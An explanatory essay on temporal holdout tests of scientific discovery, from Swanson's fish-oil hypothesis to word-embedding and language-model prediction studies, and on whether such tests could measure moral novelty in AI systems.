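# Temporal Holdout Tests of Scientific Discovery and Whether They Can Test Moral Novelty

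## What a temporal holdout test is and what it would have to show about morality

A temporal holdout test checks whether a system can anticipate work that came after the material it learned from. Testers choose a cut-off date and let the system see only what existed before it. They ask for predictions or proposals, then score these against what appeared later. Researchers who search the medical literature by computer have used roughly this method since the 1990s. In 2019, materials scientists used it to argue that old abstracts already pointed towards useful compounds nobody had yet studied. Other groups have since asked language models to predict the results of experiments the models had not read about.

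A similar problem arises in ethics. A language model, a program that learns to produce text from an enormous quantity of existing text, has taken in a large share of what people have written about right and wrong. If it argues for a duty that its reader has never come across, the reader can't tell from the wording whether the claim is new or paraphrases a journal article that almost everyone has forgotten. Here, "moral novelty" means only that a claim or argument is absent from the material the system learned from, so even a monstrous claim can have it.

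Some evidence supports the worry about repetition. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) asked 590 people to compare answers to moral scenarios, some written by six language models and some by members of the public. On twelve scenarios from published research, no model did significantly worse than the humans on any of five measures, and most did better on at least one. The researchers pointed out that the models might have seen those scenarios in training, so they prepared twelve new ones from an unpublished database. On these, several models did significantly worse than people at identifying the morally relevant features. The new scenarios also hid those features among irrelevant details, so the drop can't be attributed to memory alone. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results may not hold for newer ones. A good answer to a published moral question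 is therefore weak evidence that a model can do more than repeat what it saw in training.

### The five parts of the test

The frozen input is everything the system may learn from, fixed at the cut-off date. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* (Thilakaratne, Falkner and Atapattu, 2019) surveys 176 papers on literature-based discovery, the search for unnoticed connections between published findings. It treats the choice of date as crucial because the date determines what counts as the future.

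Testers also have to choose what output to ask for. In open discovery, the system gets a problem, such as a disease, and has to find something that bears on it. In closed discovery, it gets both the disease and a candidate treatment and looks for what connects them. Closed questions are easier to score, but whoever writes them has already done much of the discovery by pairing the disease with the treatment.

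The answer key is the later record or measurement against which the testers score the output. In the standard version for scientific text, the key consists of pairs of terms that occur together in articles after the cut-off date and never did before. This key records what scientists went on to write about, so it pairs a drug with a disease whether the drug worked or failed. An independent check is a way of finding out whether a claim is true without relying on the judgements under test. A clinical trial can serve as both, but a count of later articles is only an answer key.

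A baseline is the score that chance, a simple rule or a human expert would reach on the same items. Thilakaratne and colleagues list several baselines that researchers have used, including older search tools and plain word statistics. In some studies, an expert lists the connections they expect in future without seeing the system's list, and the researchers compare the two lists.

Finally, the test includes controls against leakage, which is any route by which information from after the cut-off date reaches the system. The obvious route is a misdated document, but the people running the test can also leak information, because they may know the answers and adjust the system until it gives them.

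A claim of discovery must meet three conditions. First, the result must have been absent from the input, which the freezing and the leakage controls are meant to ensure. Second, the system must have produced the result or singled it out. A program that prints every possible pairing of drug and disease will have printed all the future cures, but it deserves no credit for discovering them. The baseline is the main check on this second condition. Third, something independent must later have confirmed the result, and only some answer keys can provide that confirmation.

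### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

Literature-based discovery began with a case that had no computer system at its centre, only a reader. In 1986 Don Swanson, who taught at the University of Chicago's library school, proposed that dietary fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder in which cold shuts off the blood supply to the fingers. He had no new data. Articles on Raynaud's reported that patients tend to have unusually viscous blood and platelets that clump together easily. Articles on fish oil reported that one of its fatty acids, eicosapentaenoic acid, reduces both. Fish oil also appeared to inhibit vascular reactivity, the readiness of blood vessels to narrow, and that gave Swanson a third link to a disorder in which vessels close up in the cold. Researchers now call the pattern the ABC model: if one body of work links A to B, and another links B to C, then a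 link between A and C is worth looking into. (It is a way of getting hypotheses and no more than that. Plenty of things affect blood viscosity without doing anything for cold fingers.)

The frozen input was the medical literature that existed when Swanson wrote, so he did not need to impose a cutoff. He also took care to show that the result was absent from it. *Medical literature as a potential source of new knowledge* (Swanson, 1990) reports that the two sets of articles had no member in common, that nobody had cited them together, and that neither suggested fish oil might benefit Raynaud patients. Some later claims in the field were checked less thoroughly. Kostoff ends his chapter, *Where is the Discovery in Literature-Based Discovery?*, with examples in which fuller vetting would have been prudent before anyone reported a discovery.

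The output was a single hypothesis, which raises the question of how Swanson arrived at it. *Literature-Based Discovery by Lexical Statistics* (Lindsay and Gordon, 1999) describes a slow process of reading and guessing in which he considered and rejected many false leads. A blog essay, *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?*, adds that Swanson had Raynaud's himself and suffered from migraine, the subject of his next discovery, and argues that his success depended on a personal choice of topics. These accounts don't count against the hypothesis itself, but they weaken the idea that a method found it, since Swanson's own experience and judgment may have led him to it.

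No baseline existed, though a later paper provides something like one. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes a program that processed nearly 12.9 million records from Medline, the main index of medical articles, and ranked terms by the connections they shared with Raynaud's. Fish oil ranked 1,025th when the program simply counted shared connections, and 1,512th when it weighted each connection by how far the terms occurred together more often than chance would predict. The database held about 112,800 terms, most of which turn up somewhere on such a list, so both ranks are far better than a random draw. But both are far too low for someone who could fund only one trial to have chosen fish oil. The records ran to May 2003, well past Swanson's paper and the trial, so the ranks can't show exactly what a program would have done in 1985.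 They do suggest that shared connections alone would not have picked out fish oil.

### What the trial found

In April 1988, Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah at Albany Medical College first reported a trial that could be used to check the prediction. The full paper, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, followed in 1989. The researchers randomly assigned 32 patients to take twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, and neither the patients nor the assessors knew which. They then cooled the patients' hands in water baths and timed how long blood flow in a finger took to stop.

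In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 minutes at the start to 46.5 minutes after six weeks (p = 0.04). Among patients with primary Raynaud's, the form that occurs without an underlying disease, the researchers had been able to provoke an attack at the start in eleven on fish oil and nine on olive oil. Five of the eleven and one of the nine no longer had an attack at the six- or twelve-week visit. The researchers concluded that fish oil helps in primary Raynaud's but not in the secondary form, which accompanies diseases such as scleroderma.

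This is a real result from a proper design, but the evidence is weak. The change in median time compares the fish-oil group with its own starting point. The comparison of five in eleven with one in nine has a reported p-value of 0.05, but Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, gives about 0.16 (two-sided). Later work has added little support. *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine* (2009), a meta-analysis of treatments for Raynaud's that included three trials of essential fatty acids, found no significant differences for any nutritional supplement, though it rated most of its trials as poor quality. A separate study found no significant effect of fish oil on Raynaud's in patients with mixed cryoglobulinaemia, a blood disorder, which is consistent with the failure in secondary disease. A 2025 review, *Cold responses and hormonal echoes*, still cites only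 the Albany trial for possible benefits from fish oil.

In *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, a letter to the journal that had published his method, Swanson (1989) presented the trial as support for his main point, that unconnected literatures can yield new knowledge when someone combines them. The trial supports that point in one case, but it supports some steps of his reasoning better than others. The Albany group's measurements of time to onset, blood pressure and blood flow in the finger fit the link through vascular reactivity, but they do not show whether thinner blood or less sticky platelets played any part. The trial is a better check because doctors at another institution ran it, not Swanson. But if those doctors also thought of fish oil without having read him, then specialists could reach the idea by ordinary means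 at about the same time, which provides a rough human baseline.

### Knowing the answers beforehand

Swanson published his hypothesis about two years before the first report of the trial. This made it a prospective test, in which predictions are on record before anyone knows the answers. Most work since has used retrospective tests, in which the people running the test already know the answers.

Attempts to repeat Swanson's discovery by machine show the difference. Lindsay and Gordon wrote software that counted words and phrases in the literature up to the time of his discovery. They used it to get from Raynaud's to blood, then to blood viscosity, then to fish oil. The statistics supported the first step, since "blood" was the second most prominent substantive term in the Raynaud's articles. But "scleroderma" also scored very high, and Lindsay and Gordon concede that following it would have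 been just as defensible. Someone who already knows that the answer is fish oil can tell which term to follow, so knowledge of the future can leak into a test even when its input contains no later documents.

Thilakaratne and colleagues object that researchers who replicate a famous discovery can tune their system until it finds that discovery and little else. Arrowsmith, a program that Swanson built with Neil Smalheiser, replicated earlier discoveries of his but then failed to recover another, the link between the amino acid arginine and a growth-related protein called somatomedin C. Thilakaratne and colleagues prefer to run the test from many starting points (one team used a hundred) and score the whole list of proposals against the later literature. They call this unbiased, which is a slight overstatement. It removes the temptation to aim at one known target, but a team can still look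 at its score, change a setting and run the test again. Only a prospective test fully prevents this, and it requires waiting. Swanson waited two years, but moral opinion on a large question can take generations to change.

### New, correct and accepted

Someone who says that a model has made a moral discovery may be claiming that its output is new, that it is correct, or that people will come to accept it. Each claim needs different evidence. Whether the output is new depends on what was in the model's input, which researchers can in principle check by using a frozen body of text with good leakage controls. Whether people come to accept it depends on later history, so a later record of laws, surveys or books can serve as the answer key. "Uptake" here means the wide acceptance of a moral idea, as distinct from its first statement. Correctness needs an independent check, and moral claims have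 no equivalent of a laboratory test.

Even in medicine, novelty, correctness and uptake don't always occur together. The fish-oil hypothesis was new in 1986, and one small trial suggests that it was partly correct, yet it had almost no uptake. *Extending the mutual information measure* reports a search, some fifteen years after the trial, that found five papers on Raynaud's and fish oil, three of them about text mining.

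In ethics, an idea can be widely accepted and still be wrong. The idea that states should stop "unfit" people from having children won wide acceptance in the early twentieth century. A temporal holdout test with a cut-off date of 1880 and an answer key from 1920 would have given a system credit for predicting it. The idea was also less new than its supporters thought, since Plato had proposed managed breeding in the *Republic*. Kilov and colleagues compare the problem to arithmetic. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would also reproduce their mistakes, and nobody would call it good at mathematics. The comparison is apt but limited, because arithmetic has proofs to show which answers are mistakes and ethics has no equivalent.

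What could play that role for morality depends on what moral claims are, and philosophers disagree about that. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Constructivists hold that moral claims can be true, but that their truth depends on the outcome of a suitable procedure of reasoning or agreement. Expressivists hold that the main function of a moral sentence is to express an attitude, such as disapproval or a commitment to act, rather than to describe a fact. Error theorists hold that moral sentences are meant to describe facts of a special kind, but that no such facts exist, so every claim that an act is morally wrong or required is false.

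## Ranking unstudied materials from old abstracts

Swanson found his hypothesis by reading and tested one disease at a time. Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019), based mainly at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, used a program to rank thousands of candidates and ran a temporal holdout test with eighteen cut-off dates. Their paper, *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, describes a search for thermoelectric materials, which turn a temperature difference into a voltage and so can recover power from waste heat. A review of the field, *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction using Machine Learning* (2026), still calls their study the "defining demonstration" that word embeddings can reveal links between materials and properties that no text states.

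### From abstracts to vectors

The team collected about 3.3 million abstracts published between 1922 and 2018 in more than 1,000 journals. Many had nothing to do with inorganic materials, so the researchers labelled about 1,100 by hand as relevant or irrelevant, trained a classifier on the labels, and kept the 1.5 million abstracts it classified as relevant. They also standardised chemical formulae so that NiFe and Fe₅₀Ni₅₀ counted as the same word.

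They then trained Word2vec, a small neural network that represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding, here 200 numbers long. They used the skip-gram version, which learns to predict the words within eight places of a given word. It adjusts the embeddings as it learns, and words that appear in similar surroundings end up with similar embeddings. For instance, the five materials with embeddings closest to that of LiCoO₂, a common cathode material in lithium-ion batteries, are all lithium-ion cathode materials too. The network was given no explicit chemical information, and it processes a formula like any other word.

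Arithmetic on the vectors also solved roughly half of the materials analogies that the team set. For example, if you take the vector for "ferromagnetic", subtract the one for NiFe and add the one for IrMn, the nearest word is "antiferromagnetic", which correctly describes IrMn. The researchers chose the network's settings by its score on these and grammatical analogies, so they did not tune it to the later discoveries used in the holdout test.

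### How the ranking works

"Thermoelectric" and "Bi₂Te₃" are both words, so each has a vector, and one can measure how close the two vectors are. The team noticed that some materials had vectors close to the one for "thermoelectric" even though no abstract mentioned them alongside the word, and treated these cases as predictions.

Skip-gram learns two vectors for every word. It uses one, *w*, when the word is the starting point, and the other, *o*, when the word is the thing to predict. For a material *m* and the target word *t* ("thermoelectric"), the score is

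$$\text{score}(m) = \frac{o_m \cdot w_t}{\lVert o_m \rVert \, \lVert w_t \rVert}$$

The dot product in the numerator multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results. Dividing by the vectors' lengths gives a score between −1 and 1. The length of *w* for "thermoelectric" is the same for every material, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The team then removed every material that had appeared in an abstract with any of nine keywords, including "thermoelectric", "seebeck", "thermopower" and "zT". The highest-ranked materials that remained were the predictions.

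It helps to be clear about what a high score means. In the basic form of skip-gram, the probability that *m* turns up near *t* is

$$P(m \mid t) = \frac{\exp(o_m \cdot w_t)}{\sum_v \exp(o_v \cdot w_t)}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A larger dot product therefore means that the network expects to see the two words together more often. Tshitoyan and colleagues interpret their ranking in this way, as the likelihood that a material will appear in an abstract with "thermoelectric" although it never has. So the score is in the first place a forecast about abstracts. It takes a further step to conclude that the material would make a good thermoelectric.

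Researchers can trace a prediction through the terms that link a material to "thermoelectric". CsAgGa₂Se₄ ranked third on the team's list from the full set of abstracts. The network predicts that it will appear near "chalcogenide", "band gap", "optoelectronic" and "photovoltaic applications", and those terms in turn lie close to "thermoelectric". Many good thermoelectrics are chalcogenides (compounds of sulphur, selenium or tellurium), and most have a band gap, a range of energies that electrons in the material cannot take. This is the same pattern as Swanson's, except that the network uses many linking terms at once and no reader chooses between them.

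### Eighteen cut-off years

For the holdout test, the team made eighteen smaller collections of abstracts, one for each cut-off year from 2001 to 2018. The 2015 collection, for example, contained only abstracts published before 1 January 2015. The team trained new embeddings on each collection and took the top 50 materials that had not yet appeared with a thermoelectric keyword. A prediction counted as a hit if the material appeared with one in a later abstract.

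On average, a top-50 material was eight times as likely as a random material from the same unstudied pool to be studied as a thermoelectric within the next five years. The advantage fell to three times when the team compared the top 50 with random materials that had a non-zero band gap according to physical calculations. Dividing eight by three suggests that someone who knew only that thermoelectrics should have a band gap could already beat a random draw by a factor of about 2.7. The embeddings contributed the remaining factor of three. A specialist in thermoelectrics writing down fifty guesses would be a harder baseline to beat, but neither comparison used one.

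In its announcement of the paper, Berkeley Lab reported a fourfold advantage over random choice, compared with eightfold in the paper. The lab didn't explain the difference or give a time window for its figure.

The team found similar trends with the same embeddings when they replaced "thermoelectric" with "photovoltaics", "ferroelectric" and "topological insulator". For topological insulators they could go back only to 2011, because before then the phrase was too rare in the abstracts to have a vector. A method that ranks things by their closeness to a word can't be applied before people start using the word.

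The team searched the literature by hand for the first 150 predictions from the full collection and found that scientists had already studied 48 of these supposedly unstudied materials (32%) as thermoelectrics, in papers that the collection did not include. Many of those papers were less than two years old. A result's absence from the collection therefore shows that the system didn't copy it, but not that nobody had reached it. The researchers removed such cases from the list of 50 that they published, but the historical tests could have the same problem. If someone had studied a material in 2005 in a paper outside the collection, the 2009 model's input would not include that study, and the material would count as a successful prediction when a second paper appeared.

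### Five predictions from 2009

The team followed the top five predictions from the 2009 collection in detail. The best known is CuGaTe₂. Researchers first reported it as a thermoelectric in 2012, and by 2019 it was among the best available. The embeddings would have ranked it in the top five four years before the 2012 report.

Researchers took longer to suggest that two others, ReS₂ and CdIn₂Te₄, might be good thermoelectrics. Those suggestions appeared in the literature about eight or nine years after the embeddings would have listed the materials. The last two, HgZnTe and SmInO₃, were still unstudied in 2019. Tshitoyan and colleagues point out that they contain toxic or expensive elements (mercury in HgZnTe, samarium and indium in SmInO₃). That may be why nobody had tried them, though CdIn₂Te₄ also contains indium, as well as toxic cadmium. SmInO₃ also fell in the ranking as the team added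 later abstracts.

The number of successes depends on how they are counted. In its announcement, Berkeley Lab counted three of the five materials as since "discovered". Only CuGaTe₂ is a hit within the five-year window that the team used for its main result. The paper describes ReS₂ and CdIn₂Te₄ only as materials that the literature suggested were good, which is a weaker claim than discovery.

ReS₂ also shows how hard it can be to tell evidence from fashion. Its rank jumped in 2015, soon after SnSe, another layered material, set a record for thermoelectric performance. SnSe's success is a reason to think ReS₂ might work too, so the jump could reflect real evidence. But a record like that also tends to draw many laboratories to layered materials, whether or not most of them turn out to be any good.

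### Hits and the base rate

A small invented example shows what a ratio like "eight times" does and doesn't mean. Suppose a system lists 50 unstudied materials, and within five years scientists study 8 of them as thermoelectrics. Its hit rate is 8/50, or 16%. Suppose also that scientists study 2% of all unstudied materials in the same period. This 2% is the base rate. The ratio is

$$\frac{8/50}{0.02} = \frac{0.16}{0.02} = 8$$

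A random list of 50 would contain one hit on average. If each pick had an independent 2% chance of being a hit, fewer than one in 100,000 random lists would contain eight or more, so luck is a poor explanation for eight hits.

Even so, 42 of the 50 materials on the list are wrong, or at least unconfirmed. The list also misses most of the materials that scientists will go on to study. If the pool holds 5,000 unstudied materials, scientists will go on to study 100 of them, and the list includes only 8 of those. The ratio of the list's hit rate to the base rate also depends heavily on the base rate. With the same 8 hits and a base rate of 10%, the ratio drops to 1.6. With a base rate of 0.2%, a single lucky hit would give a ratio of 10, so readers need to see the number of hits and the base rate along with the ratio.

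The calculation requires a finite list of candidates because the base rate is a share of that list. In materials science, the list consists of formulas that the abstracts mention, but ethics has no comparable list of moral claims that nobody has yet considered.

### Studied is not the same as good

As in literature-based discovery, a prediction counts as a hit if scientists later wrote about it, so an abstract reporting that CuGaTe₂ performs terribly would also have counted. Tshitoyan and colleagues acknowledge that Word2vec can't handle negation, but say this matters less because abstracts tend to emphasise positive findings. That is reasonable, but the test therefore depends on how scientists write abstracts.

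The paper also includes two checks of a different sort, which concern the physical properties of the materials. The quality of a thermoelectric is usually expressed as

$$zT = \frac{S^2 \sigma T}{\kappa}$$

where *S* is the Seebeck coefficient (the voltage per degree of temperature difference), σ is the electrical conductivity, *T* the temperature and κ the thermal conductivity. The part *S*²σ is called the power factor. Physicists can estimate it with density functional theory, a method for calculating the behaviour of electrons in a material from the laws of physics.

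The researchers had calculated estimates of the power factor for 9,483 compounds that also appeared in their abstracts. They did not use these estimates to train the embeddings. Of the compounds, 1,820 had already appeared with a thermoelectric keyword, which left 7,663 candidates. The ten candidates that the embeddings ranked highest had an average power factor of 40.8 microwatts per centimetre per kelvin squared, compared with 11.5 for all candidates and 17.0 for the known thermoelectrics. The three best of the ten were above the 95th percentile of known thermoelectrics.

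For the other check, the team ranked 83 materials by embedding score and by performance measured in the laboratory, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed, where 100% means identical orders and 0% means no relation. Agreement was 59% for the power factor and 52% for zT. Calculated power factors had only 31% agreement with the same kind of measurement, so for these materials the embeddings, which were based only on text, matched the measured ranking better than the physics calculations did.

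Only checks of this sort directly test whether the predictions are true, because a compound's power factor doesn't depend on how many laboratories study it. If funding for thermoelectrics had dried up in 2009, the system would have scored almost no hits, even though CuGaTe₂ would have been just as good a thermoelectric as it is now. If a craze had led laboratories to test everything containing tellurium, a list full of tellurium compounds would have scored very well even if every one of them had failed.

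The two kinds of evidence are related, because scientists have reasons for what they choose to study. In the paper's figures, the materials that scientists had chosen to study as thermoelectrics had calculated power factors about one and a half times as high as those of materials they had not. This is a rough measure of the connection, but it suggests that later study is fairly weak evidence of a good property.

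The physical checks have weaknesses too. The power factor leaves out thermal conductivity, so a material can score well and still be a poor thermoelectric because it conducts heat too easily. The calculations are also rough, as the 31% shows. The laboratory measurements are better evidence of performance, but they cover materials that somebody had already measured, and the embeddings came from abstracts that may have praised the best of them. Agreement on those 83 materials shows that the embeddings captured knowledge already in the literature, but it doesn't test predictions about unstudied materials. The best evidence would be a laboratory measurement of a material that the system had picked out before anyone tried it. CuGaTe₂ comes closest, though the team found that case by looking back. While the paper was in preparation and review, other groups reported that some of the materials on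 its published list of 50 were good thermoelectrics. Anyone can now use that list as a prospective test by checking it against later results.

### Predicting where scientists will look

If the score is a forecast about abstracts, the system may have learned where scientists will turn next rather than which materials are good. The strongest evidence for this comes from *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, by Sourati and Evans (2023), two sociologists who were trying to improve the forecasts. They repeated the Berkeley test on the same 1.5 million articles, with a cut-off at the start of 2001 and hits counted to the end of 2018. They then ran it again with a system that used information about who had written the papers and almost none of the papers' content.

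The system builds a network in which each paper connects its authors with the materials and properties it mentions, then takes random walks through it. A walk starts at a property such as thermoelectricity, picks a random paper that mentions it, picks a random author or material from that paper, and moves to another paper involving that author or material, continuing for up to 20 steps. Each step is meant to imitate a researcher talking to a co-author or reading about a compound. After 250,000 walks, the system deletes the authors and trains Word2vec on the remaining sequences as if they were sentences. A material's vector ends up close to a property's if researchers could easily get from one to the other.

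For thermoelectric, ferroelectric and photovoltaic materials, this roughly doubled the share of the top 50 that later counted as hits. The system could also predict who would make the discoveries. Of the 50 authors it ranked highest for thermoelectric or ferroelectric materials, an average of 40% published such a discovery in the following year. For photovoltaics, the figure was 20%.

Who has worked with whom has no effect on how well a compound conducts electricity. If adding that information doubles a system's score, the score must depend heavily on what researchers are likely to do next. Sourati and Evans similarly say that their own models succeed by predicting human predictions.

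The doubling somewhat overstates the role of people, because the system still clearly beat the original embeddings when the walks ignored authors and moved only between materials and properties. Sourati and Evans suspect that vague words in the abstracts add noise and that their method gains by leaving them out. Researchers' positions in the network may also carry information about materials, since a chemist who has spent years on lead compounds may know which ones are promising. None of this affects the Berkeley team's power factors or laboratory comparisons.

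Their COVID-19 test shows the effect of the answer key most clearly. With a cut-off at the beginning of 2020, the system had to pick 50 drugs from about 4,000, and a pick counted as a hit if the drug entered a registered COVID-related study, whatever the study found. By July 2021, 42% of the human-aware system's picks were hits, compared with 12% for embeddings trained on text alone. About 7% of all the drugs in the pool had entered such studies by then, so the two hit rates were about 6 and 1.7 times the base rate. The human-aware system's hits included oxygen, vitamin D and silver. It also picked progesterone, which researchers tested in two trials partly because fewer women than men were dying of the disease. This is an impressive forecast of what doctors would try in an emergency, but it doesn't show which drugs worked.

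### Hypotheses that people would miss

Sourati and Evans then turned the system round. If it can tell which ideas researchers are likely to have, it can also look for promising ideas that they are unlikely to have, which the two call "alien" hypotheses. Each candidate *x* gets the score

$$s(x) = \beta\, d(x) + (1 - |\beta|)\, p(x)$$

Here *d* measures how far the material is from the property in the network of papers and authors, and *p* measures how close the material and the property are in the text embeddings, a sign of scientific plausibility. Both are on a common scale with an average of zero. The setting β runs from −1 to 1. At −1 the system picks the materials most familiar to the researchers concerned, at 0 it uses the text alone, and at 1 it picks the most remote materials, regardless of plausibility.

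Two invented candidates show how β changes the ranking. Material A has a plausibility of 1.5 and a distance of −1, so researchers in the field know it well. Material B has a plausibility of 1.2 and a distance of 1. With β at 0, A ranks first, with a score of 1.5 to B's 1.2. With β at 0.3, B ranks first, with a score of 1.14 to A's 0.75. B is slightly less plausible, but the field would probably overlook it.

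Later publications can't score such a list properly, because a successful alien hypothesis is one that nobody publishes for a long time. But they can show whether the system avoids hypotheses that scientists would soon reach on their own. Among the predictions that scientists eventually reached, the average wait got longer as β rose for most of the properties and for 70% of the diseases tested. For COVID-19, no prediction made with β above 0.4 entered a study during the period that Sourati and Evans examined.

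The two researchers needed a way to judge the hypotheses that didn't depend on anyone having studied them. For thermoelectrics, they used the same calculated power factors as the Berkeley team. For ferroelectrics, materials with an electric polarisation that a field can reverse, they used the calculated polarisation. For diseases, they used a map of protein interactions to measure how close a drug's targets are to the proteins involved in the disease. They could get these scores for 178 of their 404 properties and diseases.

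As β rose above zero, the share of predictions that scientists later published fell quickly, while the average theoretical score generally held up until β was close to 0.4. Sourati and Evans summarise this with what they call the expectation gap:

$$\Delta = E[\beta \mid \text{plausible}] - E[\beta \mid \text{discovered}]$$

One measure subtracts the average β of predictions that scientists went on to publish from the average β of predictions with good theoretical scores, where "good" means better than the average score of the materials scientists discovered. The difference was positive in the vast majority of cases, which means that at some settings of β the system proposes plausible candidates that people would miss. The most consistently useful settings were between 0.2 and 0.3.

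The pattern holds for alopecia (hair loss) but not for glioma, a type of brain tumour. For alopecia, raising β from 0 to 0.4 cut the share of predictions that appeared in later literature from 37% to 25% and raised the average protein score from 0.152 to 0.200. For glioma, the same increase cut the share only from 35% to 28%, and the protein score fell from 0.223 to slightly below zero.

More importantly, all these scores come from calculations. The power factors are the same ones that agreed only 31% with laboratory measurements in the Berkeley paper. The ferroelectric scores are weaker still, because only 167 compounds had a value above zero and the two researchers counted every other material as zero. Nobody had synthesised an alien material or given an alien drug to a patient. The study makes a good case that researchers overlook plausible ideas, but it doesn't show how many of them would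 work.

Even so, this was the right way to set up the problem. Sourati and Evans could attempt an independent check only because physics and biology offer ways to estimate unmeasured properties.

### What later systems do

Most systems of this kind are still tested against later publications. *Automated biomedical hypothesis generation with time-aware hypergraph contrastive learning* describes this as standard practice because laboratory tests of new hypotheses are expensive. Its experiments use papers from 2000 to 2020 for training, 2021 and 2022 for tuning, and 2023 and 2024 for testing. Some groups also run laboratory tests. *Field report from Collaborative Research Center 1625* (2026) describes a project that uses text embeddings to cut a pool of possible catalysts by a factor of ten to a hundred. Its researchers can then order samples of the remaining candidates.

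Hakken, a system that Sony AI presented in September 2026, predicts which relations hold between two things, such as whether a drug prevents a disease. Besold, Akujuobi and colleagues (2026) built a network of about 7.1 million dated statements from the biomedical literature, each linking two things by one of 23 relations. The system uses the network's growth over time, along with a language model that processes sentences about each of the two things separately. Its predictions are more specific than a ranking by closeness to one word, because they distinguish "drug prevents disease" from "drug causes disease".

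The main test used a cut-off at the end of 2020. Hakken recovered 61% of the relations that appeared later, averaged over relation types, and 54% of its predictions appeared. Besold and colleagues warn against taking the second figure at face value. A prediction that hasn't appeared in print may be false, or it may be true but untested, so we don't know how many of the system's apparent errors are real. The same uncertainty applies to HgZnTe in the Berkeley test.

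Besold and colleagues conclude that recall, the share of later findings that a system predicted, is the more meaningful measure. But a system can raise its recall by predicting more. In their comparison, a crude rule-based system had a recall of 91% when common relations counted for more, compared with Hakken's 67%, but it did so by making a great many predictions that never appeared among the later findings. To guard against this, they also look at how the system orders its predictions, and they compare its recall with what it would get if they shuffled its scores at random.

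Besold and colleagues also ran the test from earlier cut-offs, in 1990, 2000 and 2010, and followed each for ten years. Recall stayed well above that of the shuffled version and fell only moderately with time, in nearly the same way from all three starting points. Leakage could have inflated these results, because the language model inside Hakken, Mistral-7B, dates from 2024, and its makers haven't specified when its training text ends. Besold and colleagues feed it only sentences from before the cut-off and call leakage very unlikely, though they can't fully exclude it. That seems too confident for the earlier cut-offs, since the model was trained on broad collections of recent text, which almost certainly include some biology from after 1990. But their previous system, which had no language model, did about as well overall in the 2020 test, so this kind of leakage probably doesn't account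 for most of Hakken's performance.

Finally, they had some predictions tested in a laboratory. Starting from genes related to ageing, Hakken produced about 1.5 million hypotheses above its confidence threshold. Software narrowed these to the mechanistically plausible ones, biologists chose three that interested them, and an outside company ran the experiments. It found evidence for two. Switching on TP53, the most commonly mutated gene in human cancer, increased the activity of a gene called BAMBI, and a drug that targets the RAF1 enzyme increased the activity of TNF, a gene involved in inflammation. The company did not observe the third, a proposed effect of SOAT1 on STAT3.

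These tests were prospective and used physical experiments, which provide much better evidence than a later co-mention. But "confirmed" overstates the RAF1 result. Hakken had predicted that RAF1 reduces TNF activity, and TNF rose after treatment with a RAF1 inhibitor, which seems to fit. However, the researchers also saw signs that the drug had activated RAF1, in which case the rise would suggest that RAF1 increases TNF activity. The experiment supports a link between RAF1 and TNF but leaves its direction in doubt.

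The two successes also have no base rate to compare against. TP53 influences many genes, so a guess that it affects a particular gene has a fair chance of being right. Measuring Hakken's contribution would require giving the same biologists plausible pairs from another source, letting them pick three in the same way, and having the same laboratory test them.

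## Predicting experimental results the model has not read

Most of the tests on materials and drugs counted a prediction as right if scientists later studied the thing predicted. With a language model, testers can instead describe an experiment and check whether the model favours the result that the experiment produced. This scores predictions against what scientists found, not just what they chose to study.

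The best-known test of this kind is BrainBench, which Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) built to find out whether language models could predict the results of neuroscience experiments. They reported in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* that the models predicted them much better than neuroscientists did. Later studies in other fields have found that models' predictions range from very good to barely better than guessing, partly because the testers posed the question in different ways.

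### Choosing between two abstracts

BrainBench uses 200 abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. For each one, a neuroscientist wrote a second version with a different result but the same background and methods. The writer might change "decreases" to "increases", for instance, or swap the roles of two brain regions. If the change made a later sentence inconsistent, the writer changed that sentence too, so that the new abstract was false but still coherent. (GPT-4 wrote another 100 pairs, which gave similar results.)

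The test-taker must pick the real abstract from two, so random guessing would score 50%. Luo and colleagues recruited 202 neuroscientists and kept 171, after dropping people who failed attention checks, never used the rating sliders or admitted to cheating. Most were doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers or academic staff, and the group averaged ten years' experience. They scored 63.4% on average. Counting only the top fifth of answers on each item, ranked by self-rated expertise, raised the score to 66.2%. The fifteen models, all from 2022 and 2023, averaged 81.4%, and all of them beat the experts' average.

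### Scoring by surprise

The models didn't give their answers in words. A language model works through a text token by token (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives each possible next token a probability. Perplexity turns these probabilities into a measure of how surprising the whole text is to the model. For a text *X* with tokens *x*₁ to *x*ₜ,

$$\text{PPL}(X) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

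where *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₍<ᵢ₎) is the probability that the model gave to token *i* after the tokens before it. The testers ran each version through the model separately and counted the one with the lower perplexity as its choice:

$$\text{choice} = \begin{cases} \text{original} & \text{if } \text{PPL}(\text{original}) < \text{PPL}(\text{altered}) \\ \text{altered} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here is an invented pair. The real abstract reports that mice forgot where their food was after researchers silenced a group of brain cells, and the altered one reports that they remembered better. Suppose the average negative log-probability per token is 2.10 for the real abstract and 2.14 for the altered one. The perplexities are

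$$e^{2.10} \approx 8.17 \qquad \text{and} \qquad e^{2.14} \approx 8.50$$

so the model gets this item right. The difference looks tiny because the two versions share most of their words. But if each abstract has 300 tokens, the total difference is 300 × 0.04 = 12, and the model gives the real abstract a probability about *e*¹², or 160,000, times as high as the altered one.

Luo and colleagues also used the size of the perplexity gap to measure a model's confidence. All fifteen models were right more often when the gap was large. The experts were also more accurate when they rated their confidence higher, but they and the models found different items hard. The correlation between the items' difficulty for a model and for the experts was only 0.15 on average, compared with 0.75 between two models.

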